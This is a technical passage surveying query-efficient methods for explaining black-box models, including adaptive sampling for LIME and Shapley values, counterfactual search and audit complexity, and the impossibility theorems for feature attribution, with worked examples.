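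S-LIME can also be consistent and wrong. In one test on a smooth function, it picked the same features in the same order in all 20 runs. Zhou and colleagues expected *x*₁ to rank before *x*₂, but their formula gives a slightly larger slope at the test point for *x*₂ (11.3) than for *x*₁ (10.9). Their measure of overlap would not show which order S-LIME chose. The example also shows that a ranking can take many queries to settle, even on a smooth model, when two features have almost the same effect.

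### Choosing the next input to query

BayesLIME uses focused sampling to decide where to place additional queries. It generates a batch of candidate masks, calculates the uncertainty in the surrogate's prediction for each, and favours the most uncertain ones when choosing which to query. On photographs of French bulldogs, focused sampling needed about 300 queries to come within a set distance of a 10,000-mask explanation, while random sampling needed more than 450.

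Although the procedure runs in stages, it hardly adapts to the model. The uncertainty about a mask *z* is

$$\mathrm{var}(z) \approx (z^{\mathsf T} V z + 1)\,s^2$$

where the matrix *V* depends only on which masks the explainer has already queried. The model's outputs enter through *s*², which multiplies every candidate's uncertainty equally. A larger misfit makes the explainer favour the top candidates more strongly, but the order of the candidates stays the same. Choosing the mask with the largest *z*ᵀ*Vz* is also a standard way to build a D-optimal design step by step, so a user could get most of the benefit by fixing a good design in advance.

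The explainer needs a more flexible surrogate if the outputs are to affect where it places queries. *Select Wisely and Explain* (Saini and Prasad, 2021) uses a Gaussian process, which predicts the output at every input, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from earlier queries. How fast the uncertainty grows along each feature depends on a length-scale estimated from the outputs. A long length-scale means the output changes slowly along that feature, so one query is informative about a wide range of values.

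Their method, UnRAvEL, picks the next query by maximising

$$-\left\|x - x_0 - \frac{\bar\sigma\,\epsilon}{\log n}\right\| + \sigma_n(x)$$

where *x*₀ is the explained input, σₙ(*x*) is the process's uncertainty at *x*, σ̄ is the average spread of the features and ε is a random number. The first term favours queries near the input, with a random shift that shrinks as the number of queries *n* grows. The second favours places where the process is still uncertain. Saini and Prasad present it as an advantage that the queries eventually coincide with the input itself. But for a model with fixed outputs, querying the same input again returns the same number and adds nothing about the slopes.

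They compared top-five lists from 50 runs with 100 queries each. The table shows the average overlap between lists.

| Dataset and explained model | LIME | UnRAvEL, linear kernel | UnRAvEL, flexible kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, support vector classifier | 0.257 | 0.501 | 0.854 |
| Breast cancer, support vector classifier | 0.174 | 0.345 | 0.705 |
| Adult, support vector classifier | 0.480 | 0.598 | 0.712 |
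| Body fat, tree ensemble | 0.336 | 0.538 | 0.461 |
| Boston house prices, tree ensemble | 0.313 | 0.497 | 0.299 |

The flexible kernel did much better than LIME on the three classifiers but slightly worse on Boston house prices, where the explained model was an ensemble of decision trees. This fits the Gaussian process's built-in assumption that outputs change gradually rather than in jumps. The evidence is only suggestive, because the datasets and tasks changed along with the type of model. LIME ranks features by slope, whereas UnRAvEL can rank them by length-scale. Length-scale has no sign, so it doesn't show whether, for example, debt raised or lowered an applicant's score.

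If a neighbourhood covers several linear pieces of a ReLU network, a linear fit mixes their different slopes. For |*x*| explained at 0.1, samples within 0.1 of the input give the correct slope of 1, but samples spread evenly within 1 of it give 0.15. Narrowing the neighbourhood too far, however, makes the fit numerically unstable. Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and Shanmugam (2022), in *Is this the Right Neighborhood?*, propose a method meant to recover the local slope whatever width the user starts with. They prove that their adaptive neighbourhood sampling scheme can need far fewer queries. On real data, they report large query savings and explanations that stayed accurate and stable across widths.

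That aim makes sense when the input lies inside one linear piece and the user wants that piece's slope. It makes less sense for the ripple function, where different slopes describe small and large changes. An explainer that returned the same slope at every width would be wrong for one of them.

### Choosing the next mask

The case for adaptive placement is clearer for Shapley values. Leverage SHAP and Regression MSR treat all masks of the same size alike. But if two of twenty features produce almost all the interactions, masks that include only one of those two are far more informative than the rest.

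Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in *ShaplEIG*, model the outputs over masks with a Gaussian process. The assumed correlation between two masks is a product with one factor for each feature on which they differ:

$$k(z,z') = \prod_{j:\,z_j\neq z'_j} e^{-1/\ell_j^2}$$

A feature with a long length-scale ℓⱼ has a factor near one, so masks that differ only in that feature should have nearly the same output. Because Shapley values are weighted sums of the outputs, the process also estimates them jointly, along with their uncertainty. ShaplEIG then queries the mask with the largest expected reduction in that uncertainty, re-estimates the length-scales, and repeats.

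In one example, a model has three features. The first two each add 1 to the output, plus another 1 when both are present, and the third adds 0.01. ShaplEIG starts with the empty mask, the full mask and each feature alone. From these five outputs it estimates a length-scale of 0.8 for each of the first two features and 3.9 for the third. Because the first two have shorter length-scales, it queries them together next, which reveals their joint effect and cuts the mean squared error of the scores from 0.024 to about 0.000005. Querying either of the other pairs would have left an error of about 0.0009. When the output depends only on how many features a mask keeps, the length-scales are all equal and give no basis for choosing one pair over another.

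In tests with up to 512 evaluations and 8 to 101 features or other components, ShaplEIG was at least as accurate as KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP, permutation sampling and Regression MSR, except over short ranges of the budget. To separate the effect of mask choice from that of the Gaussian process, Rundel and colleagues fitted the same process to masks chosen by other methods. ShaplEIG's masks generally gave the best results, though random and leverage-based masks did slightly better for the first hundred evaluations on the largest problems. Choosing the mask with the most uncertain output, the principle behind focused sampling, was often worse than choosing at random. An uncertain output may have little influence on the scores, so evaluating that mask can waste a query.

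#### From hours to a minute

ShaplEIG's weakness is computing time. Re-estimating the length-scales took up to 2 minutes per step with 16 features or fewer and up to 25 minutes with about 100. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) reduces this time by a factor of 233 to 1,634, with about the same accuracy on average.

ShapleyOG queries each mask together with its opposite and models half the difference between the two outputs. As with OddSHAP, this discards the terms that cannot affect Shapley values. It also halves the number of data points, which makes the slowest matrix calculation up to eight times faster. ShapleyOG re-estimates the length-scales only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. On the crime data, with 101 features and 2,048 evaluations, these changes together cut the computing time from 18 hours to less than a minute.

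With fixed length-scales, the next mask depends on the masks already queried, not on their outputs. In the schedule for the crime data, the outputs can therefore change the plan at only four points, after 204, 256, 512 and 1,024 evaluations. Between those points, an explainer could choose all the masks in advance and send them at once, which is useful for language models that accept many requests in parallel.

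The tests covered 15 models with 13 to 111 features. Averaged over the 14 models with results at every budget, ShapleyOG had the lowest error from 256 to 8,192 evaluations and matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations. The next table gives ShapleyOG's average rank among seven methods on some of the models. A rank of 1.0 means it was the most accurate in practically every run.

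| Explained model | Features | 256 evaluations | 1,024 evaluations | 4,096 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fires | 13 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Film reviews, text network | 14 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Adult census | 14 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| DINOv2, image network | 16 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Credit | 20 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Bankruptcy | 64 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Crime | 101 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

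ShapleyOG came first at every budget on all five models with 64 or more features. Methods with fixed sampling plans won only on models with at most 20 features. One likely reason is that 4,096 evaluations cover a quarter of all masks for 14 features, which leaves little to gain from choosing masks carefully. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ShapleyOG's rank improved as the budget grew on film reviews and worsened on the census data. Rundel and colleagues say they do not know which properties of a model cause the difference.

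Whether the method saves time depends on how long each query takes. At 2,048 evaluations with about 100 features, ShapleyOG's own calculations take roughly a minute. If a query takes a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP can run 6,000 more queries in that minute and is more accurate for the same total time. ShapleyOG is more accurate if a query takes a tenth of a second, because OddSHAP can then run only 600 more. Most commercial language models take longer than a tenth of a second per query, so adaptive mask choice is already worthwhile for them when the prompt has many parts to score.

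### Giving some predictions more queries than others

A bank that explains thousands of decisions can also move queries from easy predictions to hard ones. Suppose the surrogate typically misses by 5 points for one applicant and by 20 for another, and the bank has 1,700 masks to split between them. The typical error of a score is 2*r*/√*m*, where *r* is the surrogate's typical miss and *m* is the number of masks for that applicant. This gives the following results.

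| How the bank divides the masks | Masks | Error for the first applicant | Error for the second applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 850 and 850 | 0.34 | 1.37 |
| In proportion to the misfit | 340 and 1,360 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| In proportion to the squared misfit | 100 and 1,600 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dividing the queries in proportion to the misfit minimizes the total squared error, while using the squared misfit makes both applicants' scores equally precise, which a bank may consider fairer. Although one applicant's case is four times as rugged as the other's, the larger error falls by only about a quarter. Adjusting the allocation helps much more when many predictions need almost no queries.

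Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, start with a network trained to predict Shapley values directly from the input, which takes one calculation per prediction. This explainer is called amortised because the computation used to train it is spread over many later explanations. It is fast but sometimes badly wrong, so they estimate which explanations are likely to be poor and use extra queries only for those.

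They test two warning signs that the explainer may be wrong: disagreement among 20 copies of it trained with different random seeds, and the output of a separate network trained to predict its error. Keeping only the half of the predictions with the best warning scores reduced the explainer's mean squared error from 0.014 to 0.003 on the Adult data and from 0.032 to 0.007 on a language model that detects toxic text. The reduction was smaller on news articles, from 0.032 to 0.025.

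For a flagged prediction, the method blends the cheap explanation with a sampled one:

$$\hat\phi = \lambda\,\hat\phi_{\text{cheap}} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat\phi_{\text{sampled}}$$

If the two explanations have independent errors with mean squares *A* and *B*, the best λ is *B*/(*A* + *B*), and the blend has a mean squared error of *AB*/(*A* + *B*). With *A* = 4 and *B* = 1, the blend's error is 0.8, lower than that of either explanation alone. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate λ from data, separately for each group of predictions with similar warning scores.

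Blending mattered most on the news data, where KernelSHAP used 32 queries for 58 features. That is too few to determine 58 scores, and replacing the low-compute explanations with sampled ones increased the average error, while blending the two reduced it. On restaurant reviews, applying the blend to the 20 per cent of explanations with the worst warning scores also improved the poorest results. After blending, the worst 4 per cent of explanations agreed better with the reference ranking than the worst 10 per cent of the original ones did.

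The sampled explanations of text used 12 random orderings, or 1,201 queries for a text with 100 words. Using them for only a fifth of the predictions lowers the average to about 240 queries per text. This average excludes the sampled explanations needed for training, so the method suits a bank with a steady stream of applications rather than a user with a single question. The warning signs may also fail for an applicant unlike anyone in the training data, because all 20 copies of the explainer can make the same mistake.

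### When the outputs can improve placement

Adaptive placement may not help for a uniformly smooth model. Nikolai Bakhvalov proved in 1971 that choosing queries based on earlier outputs cannot reduce the worst-case error if two conditions hold. First, the quantity sought must be a weighted sum or average of outputs, as Shapley values and fitted slopes are. Second, the set of possible models must contain the negative of every member and every weighted average of two members, as the set of all models with curvature below a known limit does.

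To see why, suppose that every query returns zero. The adaptive method then makes a series of queries that can be listed in advance. Some smooth model is zero at all of those points but has a slope of, say, 3 at the explained input. Its negative is also zero at those points and has a slope of −3 at the input. The method gives the same estimate for both models, so it must be wrong by at least 3 for one of them. If 3 is the largest slope possible at the input for a model in the set that is zero at those points, a fixed plan that makes the same queries and uses a suitable formula is never wrong by more than 3 for any model in the set.

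The theorem concerns where to place a given number of queries. A pilot can still help the user decide when to stop, because the user rarely knows the limit on curvature. A fixed budget that is safe for the most rugged plausible model will use more queries than most other models need.

Choosing where to query can help a great deal when the model is rough only at a boundary. Suppose a score drops by 10 points at some unknown debt between 0 and 10 and is constant elsewhere. Ten evenly spaced queries locate the drop to within 0.9, while ten queries that each halve the remaining interval locate it to within 0.01. The theorem does not apply here, because averaging two models with one drop each gives a model with two drops.

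The advantage of adaptive search over an even grid shrinks as features are added. To locate a boundary to within a hundredth of the range of two features, a grid needs 10,000 queries, while a search that refines only the squares the boundary crosses needs several hundred. To locate it to within a quarter of the range of ten features, the grid needs about a million queries and the search still needs hundreds of thousands. With *d* features, doubling the precision requires 2^*d* times as many grid queries and 2^(*d*−1) times as many adaptive queries, and for ten features both are prohibitive. An explainer that needs only one point on the boundary, such as the nearest change that reverses a decision, can use far fewer queries, and Blanc and colleagues relate the number it needs to the model's sensitivity.

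ShapleyOG benefits from a different kind of structure, in which a few features, not known in advance, matter far more than the others. Adaptive queries can concentrate on these features once the outputs show which they are. Fixed queries can sometimes exploit the same structure, as in compressed sensing, so the benefit of adapting depends on the surrogate as well as the model.

UnRAvEL, ShaplEIG and ShapleyOG estimate how fast the output changes along each feature, but apply that estimate across the whole input space. They can therefore detect that debt matters more than age. They are poorly suited to a score that is flat for most applicants and steep near a cut-off, even though adaptive placement should in theory help most with such a score. A length-scale that suits the flat region makes the Gaussian process underestimate uncertainty near the cut-off, while one that suits the cut-off wastes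 queries on the flat region.

### What a smooth-looking pilot can miss

Any method that learns from a pilot sample can stop too early if the pilot misses the rugged part of the model. The ripple function is the simplest example. If queries are spaced exactly one wavelength (0.126) apart, they all land at the same position on the wave, and their outputs lie on a line with a slope of 1. The misfit is zero, and the true slope of 6 at the input can't be detected from the outputs. Random spacing would almost certainly reveal the wave.

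Random masks can also miss a sharp change in the model's score. Suppose a credit model with 20 features is exactly additive, except that its score drops by 60 points for one particular way of keeping or removing seven of them. On average, one random mask in 128 matches that combination, so a pilot of 200 has about a 21 per cent chance of containing no match. In that case, BayesLIME would measure practically no misfit and report wrong scores for those seven features with almost no uncertainty.

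The error in the scores is limited, however. If the model departs from an additive pattern by at most *D* points in a share *p* of the masks, each of LIME's scores under equal weights changes by at most 2*pD*. In this example, each of the seven scores is off by about 0.9 points, while the surrogate's prediction for the missed combination is off by about 60.

This limit gives a minimum size for the pilot. If *n* random masks show no departure, the share *p* is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. If the largest possible departure is 100 points, the scores could still be off by up to 600/*n* points. Keeping that error below 2 points takes 300 random masks, and keeping it below half a point takes 1,200. In the earlier example, BayesLIME's formula gave 96 for the smoother model, about a third of the smaller figure.

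The calculation requires masks drawn independently at random. It cannot use queries that an adaptive method chose because they seemed informative, since the method may have avoided the region where its surrogate is wrong. An explainer can reserve a few hundred queries for random masks and use them to check the finished surrogate.

Even that reserve will usually miss a combination found in only one mask in 10,000. If an applicant plans a particular change, the bank can query the model once with the changed application and read the new score, without relying on the surrogate.

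## Questions that no affordable number of queries can settle

A check with 738 fresh queries can show how accurate a surrogate is on average, regardless of the number of features. An applicant may also want to know whether any combination of small changes would reverse the decision, or which change is the smallest that would. Answering the first question means establishing something about every input in a region, and answering the second means finding one particular input. The number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of features.

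### A spike between the queries

Suppose a model has *d* features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and an explainer wants to know its output everywhere to within ε. Let the distance between two inputs be the largest change in any one feature (the maximum norm), and let *L* be the model's Lipschitz constant for that distance. The output cannot change by more than ε within a distance of ε/*L*, so each query settles the output in a small cube around it with sides of 2ε/*L*. Covering the whole space takes about

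$$\left(\frac{L}{2\varepsilon}\right)^d$$

cubes, and one query for each. With *L* = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 25 queries for two features, 9,765,625 for ten and about 95 trillion for twenty. The model here is quite smooth, since raising all ten features by 0.1 at once changes its output by at most 0.1.

No other plan can guarantee a smaller error with fewer queries. Suppose an explainer has left one cube without a query and every output so far is zero. The model may be zero everywhere, or it may have a spike in that cube that rises from zero at the faces to 0.1 at the centre, or a dip of the same depth. As in the argument behind Bakhvalov's theorem, any value the explainer reports for the centre is wrong by at least 0.1 for at least one of the spike and the dip, and adapting later queries to earlier outputs doesn't help. A limit on curvature makes the spike's width proportional to √ε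 instead of ε, which is wider, but the number of places it could be still grows exponentially with *d*.

With ten features, the spike raises the model's average output by less than a billionth, and a set of 738 random queries has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of including a point in the spike's cube. A surrogate that outputs zero everywhere would therefore pass the fidelity check, even though it is off by 0.1 at the tip of the spike.

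### The nearest change that reverses a decision

A refused applicant often wants to know the smallest set of features they would have to change to be approved. The changed application is called the nearest counterfactual, and Δ is the number of features it changes. The obvious method is to try changing each feature alone, then every pair, and so on. With 1,000 features and Δ = 3, that means up to 1,000 single changes, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

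Blanc and colleagues avoid most of this search when the model is monotone, meaning that each feature has a direction in which it can only help. The loan example is monotone if the bank approves scores of at least 50. The bank then approves every application with typical debt, but approves one with heavy debt only if the income is high and the job is not new.

Their algorithm relies on certificates, which are sets of features whose values alone determine the decision. Heavy debt and a new job are a certificate for refusal, because the bank refuses such an application whatever the income. Any change that leads to approval must therefore alter the debt or the job, so the algorithm doesn't need to try changing income alone.

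For larger models, the algorithm uses certificates to build a decision tree, but only the branches near the applicant's own path. If one change is enough, the feature to change must appear on that path. If two are needed, the algorithm switches each feature on the path in turn, follows the new path to its end, and looks there for the second. The search covers roughly *h*^Δ possibilities instead of *d*^Δ, where *h* is the length of the longest path. In a monotone model, the largest certificate any input needs is equal to the model's sensitivity *S*, which counts the features that can each flip the answer alone, and *h* is at most a fixed power of *S*. The total number of queries is

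$$S^{O(\Delta)}\cdot\log d$$

so adding features costs very little if the sensitivity stays low. The *O* in the exponent stands for an unstated constant, which makes a large difference in practice. With *S* = 5, Δ = 3 and 1,000 features, an exponent of Δ gives about 1,250 queries, 2Δ gives 156,000, and 4Δ gives 2.4 billion, many more than trying every triple.

Blanc and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs at least *S*^Ω(Δ) + Ω(log *d*) queries on some monotone models, where Ω again hides constants. Suppose the bank considers only *S* features, approves whenever the applicant changes more than Δ of them, and also approves one secret set of exactly Δ changes. A query finds this set only if it makes exactly those changes. With *S* = 20 and Δ = 3, there are 1,140 possible sets, and *q* queries have at most a (*q* + 1)/1,140 chance of finding the right one. With *S* = 1,000 and the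 same Δ, there are 166 million sets, so for a highly sensitive model, brute force is close to the best method available.

The log *d* term comes from counting the yes-or-no answers needed to tell *d* features apart. If the decision depends on one unknown feature out of 1,000, ten answers are enough to identify it, because the explainer can change half of the remaining candidates at once and keep whichever half contains the feature. A search that changes one feature at a time tests at most one new feature per query, so even this very simple model takes 500 queries for an even chance of success.

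Halving works because the features in a monotone model cannot cancel each other out. In other models, changing one feature can turn a refusal into an approval and changing a second can reverse it, so a query that changes both makes them seem irrelevant. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) show in *The Query Complexity of Certification* that finding a certificate of *k* features in an arbitrary model can take about 2^*k* queries, or about a million for *k* = 20.

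Monotonicity helps little if the explainer can't choose its queries. Suppose a model approves only applicants with good values for 20 particular features out of 1,000, and an approved applicant asks for an explanation. A random mask keeps all 20 features about once in a million draws, so LIME's 5,000 masks would almost always produce only refusals, giving every feature a score of zero. An explainer that chooses its queries can replace the features in a fixed order, use binary search to find the first one whose replacement leads to refusal, restore it, and continue with the rest. This takes about ten queries per important feature, or 200 in total. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (2022) restates the lower limit on queries for monotone models, which is also of order *k* log *d*, where *k* is the number of important features and *d* is the total number of features.

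A bank can make its model monotone by imposing that constraint during training. A user with only query access cannot confirm that the constraint holds, because the model might violate it in a region the user has not queried.

### Auditing explanations from a sample of decisions

The same difficulty arises when someone outside the company tries to check its explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who sees a random sample of people, the model's decision for each, and the company's explanation of each decision. The auditor might be a group of loan applicants who pool their letters. Each explanation is a region around the person and a simple rule meant to reproduce the model's decisions there. LIME roughly fits this description, but Shapley values don't, because they come with no region.

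An explanation's local error is the share of people in its region for whom the rule and the model disagree. The auditor wants to know how many explanations have a local error above some threshold, but can test each rule only on other sampled people who fall in the same region. Let λ be the probability that a random person falls in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, for a fixed accuracy, a sample roughly proportional to 1/λ is always enough, and that some models and explanations require one that large. Estimating one rule's local error to within 0.05 takes 738 people in its region. If the region contains one person in a million, the auditor needs a sample of about 738 million.

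Their main example shows how small the regions can become. People are equally likely to lie on any of three concentric spheres in *d* dimensions, and the model gives one answer on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite answer on the middle one. The explainer has to describe the model around a point on the outer sphere with a ball and a linear rule. For at least five dimensions, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball, or the ball contains at most a share of

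$$3^{1-d}$$

of all people. That is one in 19,683 for ten features and one in 1.2 billion for twenty.

In the proof, any ball with more people than this contains large, matching caps of the middle sphere and a neighbouring one. Each point on the smaller cap has a partner directly above it with the opposite answer. Because the spheres are curved and a linear rule's boundary is flat, the boundary can pass between the partners in at most a third of the pairs. The rule gets at least one partner wrong in each remaining pair, so its error on the two caps is at least a third. The caps hold at least half the people in the ball, so the overall error is at least a sixth.

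Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call this a simple model, but it is extremely rugged. With ten features, the outer sphere is only about three-millionths of a radius from the middle one, and the model's prediction flips within that gap. The example proves that regions can be exponentially small, but not that they usually are. If the model were linear, a single region could include everyone.

If the auditor may choose queries, λ no longer matters. An auditor who can generate realistic applications inside an explanation's region needs only 738 of them to estimate that explanation's local error to within 0.05. Doing this for 738 explanations takes about 545,000 queries, regardless of the number of features or the size of the regions. But the applications must resemble the real people in the region, because the local error is an average over those people. In the spheres example, points drawn evenly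 from a ball would practically never lie on any of the three spheres, where all the people are.

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study an auditor who chooses queries to find out whether a model uses a particular feature, such as a postcode. The auditor submits random pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If the decision differs for one pair in a hundred, 300 pairs give the auditor a 95 per cent chance of finding a difference, however many features the model has. If it differs for one pair in ten million, the auditor needs about 30 million pairs for the same chance.

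For a linear classifier, one query is enough to tell whether the postcode affects decisions if the company also supplies the nearest counterfactual. The change from the input to that counterfactual is parallel to the classifier's weight vector, so the postcode differs between the two only if it has a nonzero weight. Anchors, which are boxes in which the decision stays the same, may reveal no more than the decisions themselves in the worst case. All these results assume that the company answers truthfully. It could pass the audit by answering the auditor with a different model from the one it uses on applicants.

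### Exact scores that fit opposite models

More queries can remove the sampling error from Shapley values, but even exact values may give no information about how the model behaves near the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every scoring method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average baseline prediction, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions. Integrated Gradients uses the model's internals to average its slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

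The user sees only the explanation and has to decide which of two behaviours the model shows within a distance δ of the input, such as whether more debt raises or lowers the score. Bilodeau and colleagues add the user's worst-case probability of being right when the model shows the first behaviour to the worst-case probability of being right when it shows the second. The theorem limits this sum to 1, which the user could also achieve by tossing a coin.

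The proof requires that the baseline sometimes give the feature a value more than δ from the applicant's own, and that the class of possible models include functions that follow either behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second requirement.

A version of the debt example shows how the proof works. Suppose the applicant's score is 48, the baseline is a debt two standard deviations lower, and the model consists of straight lines between the points in this table.

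| Model | Score at baseline debt (−2) | Score at −0.5 | Score at applicant's debt (0) | Score at +0.5 | SHAP score for debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 52 | 48 | 44 | −12 |
| B | 60 | 44 | 48 | 52 | −12 |
| C | 40 | 52 | 48 | 44 | +8 |

If the applicant pays off half a standard deviation of debt, they gain 4 points under model A and lose 4 under model B, yet debt has a SHAP score of −12 in both models. Models A and C are identical near the applicant, but debt's SHAP scores in the two models have opposite signs. Adding terms for other features to a model does not change debt's score, because SHAP is linear.

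None of these models is rugged. Their steepest slope is below 11 points per standard deviation, compared with 38 for the earlier debt curve. The problem arises because the changes the user cares about are far enough from the baseline for the model's output to reverse direction in between. Bilodeau and colleagues accordingly note that limiting the Lipschitz constant does not avoid the theorem.

#### Local slopes need a limit on curvature

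Bilodeau and colleagues also state that the model's slope at the input can reliably show whether sufficiently small changes in a feature matter, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot. In their proof, how small the changes must be depends on the model, so the claim holds for a whole class of models only if one limit on curvature applies to all of them. Without that limit, a model can be flat at the input and rise steeply just beside it.

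Suppose the second derivative never exceeds *M*, and the user wants to distinguish models whose output changes by less than *s*/2 per unit of input from those whose output changes by more than *s*. The slope at the input is then enough to tell them apart for input changes of up to *s*/(2*M*). For the ripple function, whose curvature reaches 250, that distance is only 0.002 when *s* = 1. A LIME surrogate fitted in a narrow enough neighbourhood approximates the same slope, so it has the same limitation.

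#### Is the worst case too harsh?

The theorem is a worst-case result, so one pair of models like A and B is enough to prove it. To show that failures need not be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues consider a very simple, though artificial, family of models, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, where *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under their conditions on the baseline, the SHAP score at *x* = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope in more than a quarter of cases. With *n* = 2 and a baseline that is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8, the signs are opposite in about 31 per cent of cases.

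SHAP's defenders could fairly reply that a score of −12 correctly measures the effect of returning debt to its baseline, and that users should not interpret it as the effect of a small change. But users often do interpret it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues concluded that eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

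That example does not quite fit the theorem, which assumes that a feature can take many values. An eligibility rule is either in force or not, so it can only change to its baseline value. But interactions between rules can still make a Shapley value near zero misleading. In the earlier product of ten inputs, every feature scored zero although changing any one of them reversed the output.

#### Experiments on trained networks

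Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and explained 20 inputs per network. They tested whether the feature scores could predict which way the output moved when a feature changed by up to a tenth of its range, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. LIME and the gradient at the input sometimes did much better than chance on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

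The results for tables are more convincing than those for images. With about ten features, SHAP's 500 masks cover roughly half of all possible masks, so sampling error is unlikely to be the main reason it failed. On images, LIME used 100 samples for at least 784 pixels, far below the *d* + 1 threshold. The software also computed SHAP by hiding groups of pixels, although the tests were about individual pixels. Those choices may account for part of the failure, but exact slopes, which require no sampling, also did poorly on images.

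Bilodeau and colleagues established the right answers by querying each network on 20 altered copies per feature, or 200 queries for a table with ten features. SHAP used about 50,000 queries per prediction (500 masks, each combined with 100 background rows) but usually did little better than guessing.

### Querying the model on the question itself

Bilodeau and colleagues propose doing the same in practice, by defining the question precisely and querying the model on it directly. In their example, the ten features are pixels where a watermark appears on an X-ray. The user wants to know whether raising these pixels by up to 0.05, in any combination, can raise the output by at least 0.01. The model has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the maximum norm. The test makes random changes within the range and reports an effect if any change raises the output at all.

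If the largest effect lies well inside the range, the output is above its original level throughout a cube with sides of 0.02 around that point. A random query lands in the cube with probability

$$\left(\frac{0.02}{0.05}\right)^{10} \approx \frac{1}{9{,}537}$$

so about 22,000 queries detect the effect with 90 per cent probability, in line with the paper's figure of roughly 20,000. If the largest effect is at a corner of the range, only 1/1,024 of that cube lies inside it, and the same reliability takes about 22.5 million queries. The paper's calculation overlooks this case.

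| Query plan | Effects covered | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Three evenly spaced changes to each feature | One feature at a time | 30 |
| Random changes, largest effect well inside the range | Any combination, 90% detection | 22,000 |
| Random changes, largest effect at a corner | Any combination, 90% detection | 22.5 million |
| Grid with three changes per feature | Any combination, certain detection | 59,049 |

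A grid is much safer than random changes here because every point in the range is within 0.0084 of a query. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for any method, the number of queries needed grows at least roughly exponentially with the number of features. In this example, any method that never raises a false alarm needs at least about 920 queries for 90 per cent detection, even if each query also returns the model's slope.

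Far fewer queries are needed if the user can narrow the question. Testing the pixels one at a time takes 30 queries, though it would miss a watermark that has an effect only as a whole. If the model's output can only rise as each pixel gets brighter, the largest effect occurs when every pixel is at its brightest, and one query at that setting settles the question for every combination.

### Responses to the impossibility theorems

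Bilodeau and colleagues published their theorems in *PNAS* in January 2024. One response has been to give up the properties the proof relies on. *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes a method for explaining large models that doesn't require its scores to add up to the prediction, a choice its designers made partly because of these theorems. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this method, but that doesn't guarantee that the method works. LIME's scores need not add up to the prediction either, and its results on images were still close to guessing.

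*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) criticises the usual axioms more broadly and shows formally that methods satisfying a standard set of these axioms tend to produce similar scores. If so, a user who distrusts SHAP gains little by switching to another method built on the same axioms.

Another response is to keep the explanation methods but restrict the models. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a user can deduce from an explanation but not from the prediction alone. They call an explanation informative if, for some random samples of inputs, it rules out patterns of predictions that were possible before. By this definition, exact SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees that are shallow enough. Slopes are uninformative for differentiable functions in general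 but informative if the function's slopes and curvature are both low.

Suppose an applicant has a score of 48 and learns that the score's slope is −8 points per standard deviation of debt. If the curvature never exceeds 2, paying off half a standard deviation of debt must bring the score to between 51.75 and 52.25. If the curvature has no limit, the same repayment could lead to any score.

This definition is undemanding, since an explanation can satisfy it by ruling out a few patterns that nobody expected. Many explanations still fail to satisfy it, and Günther and colleagues conjecture that only simple models can have useful local explanations for every input. Their results support this conjecture for users who want to draw conclusions with certainty from the prediction and explanation alone. A user who can also make fresh random queries may still find that an explanation of a complex model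 is accurate on average.

The applicant must know the limit on curvature or depth to use the positive results. Queries alone cannot establish this limit because a spike may lie between the queried points. The company can enforce a limit during training or calculate one from the model's internal parameters.
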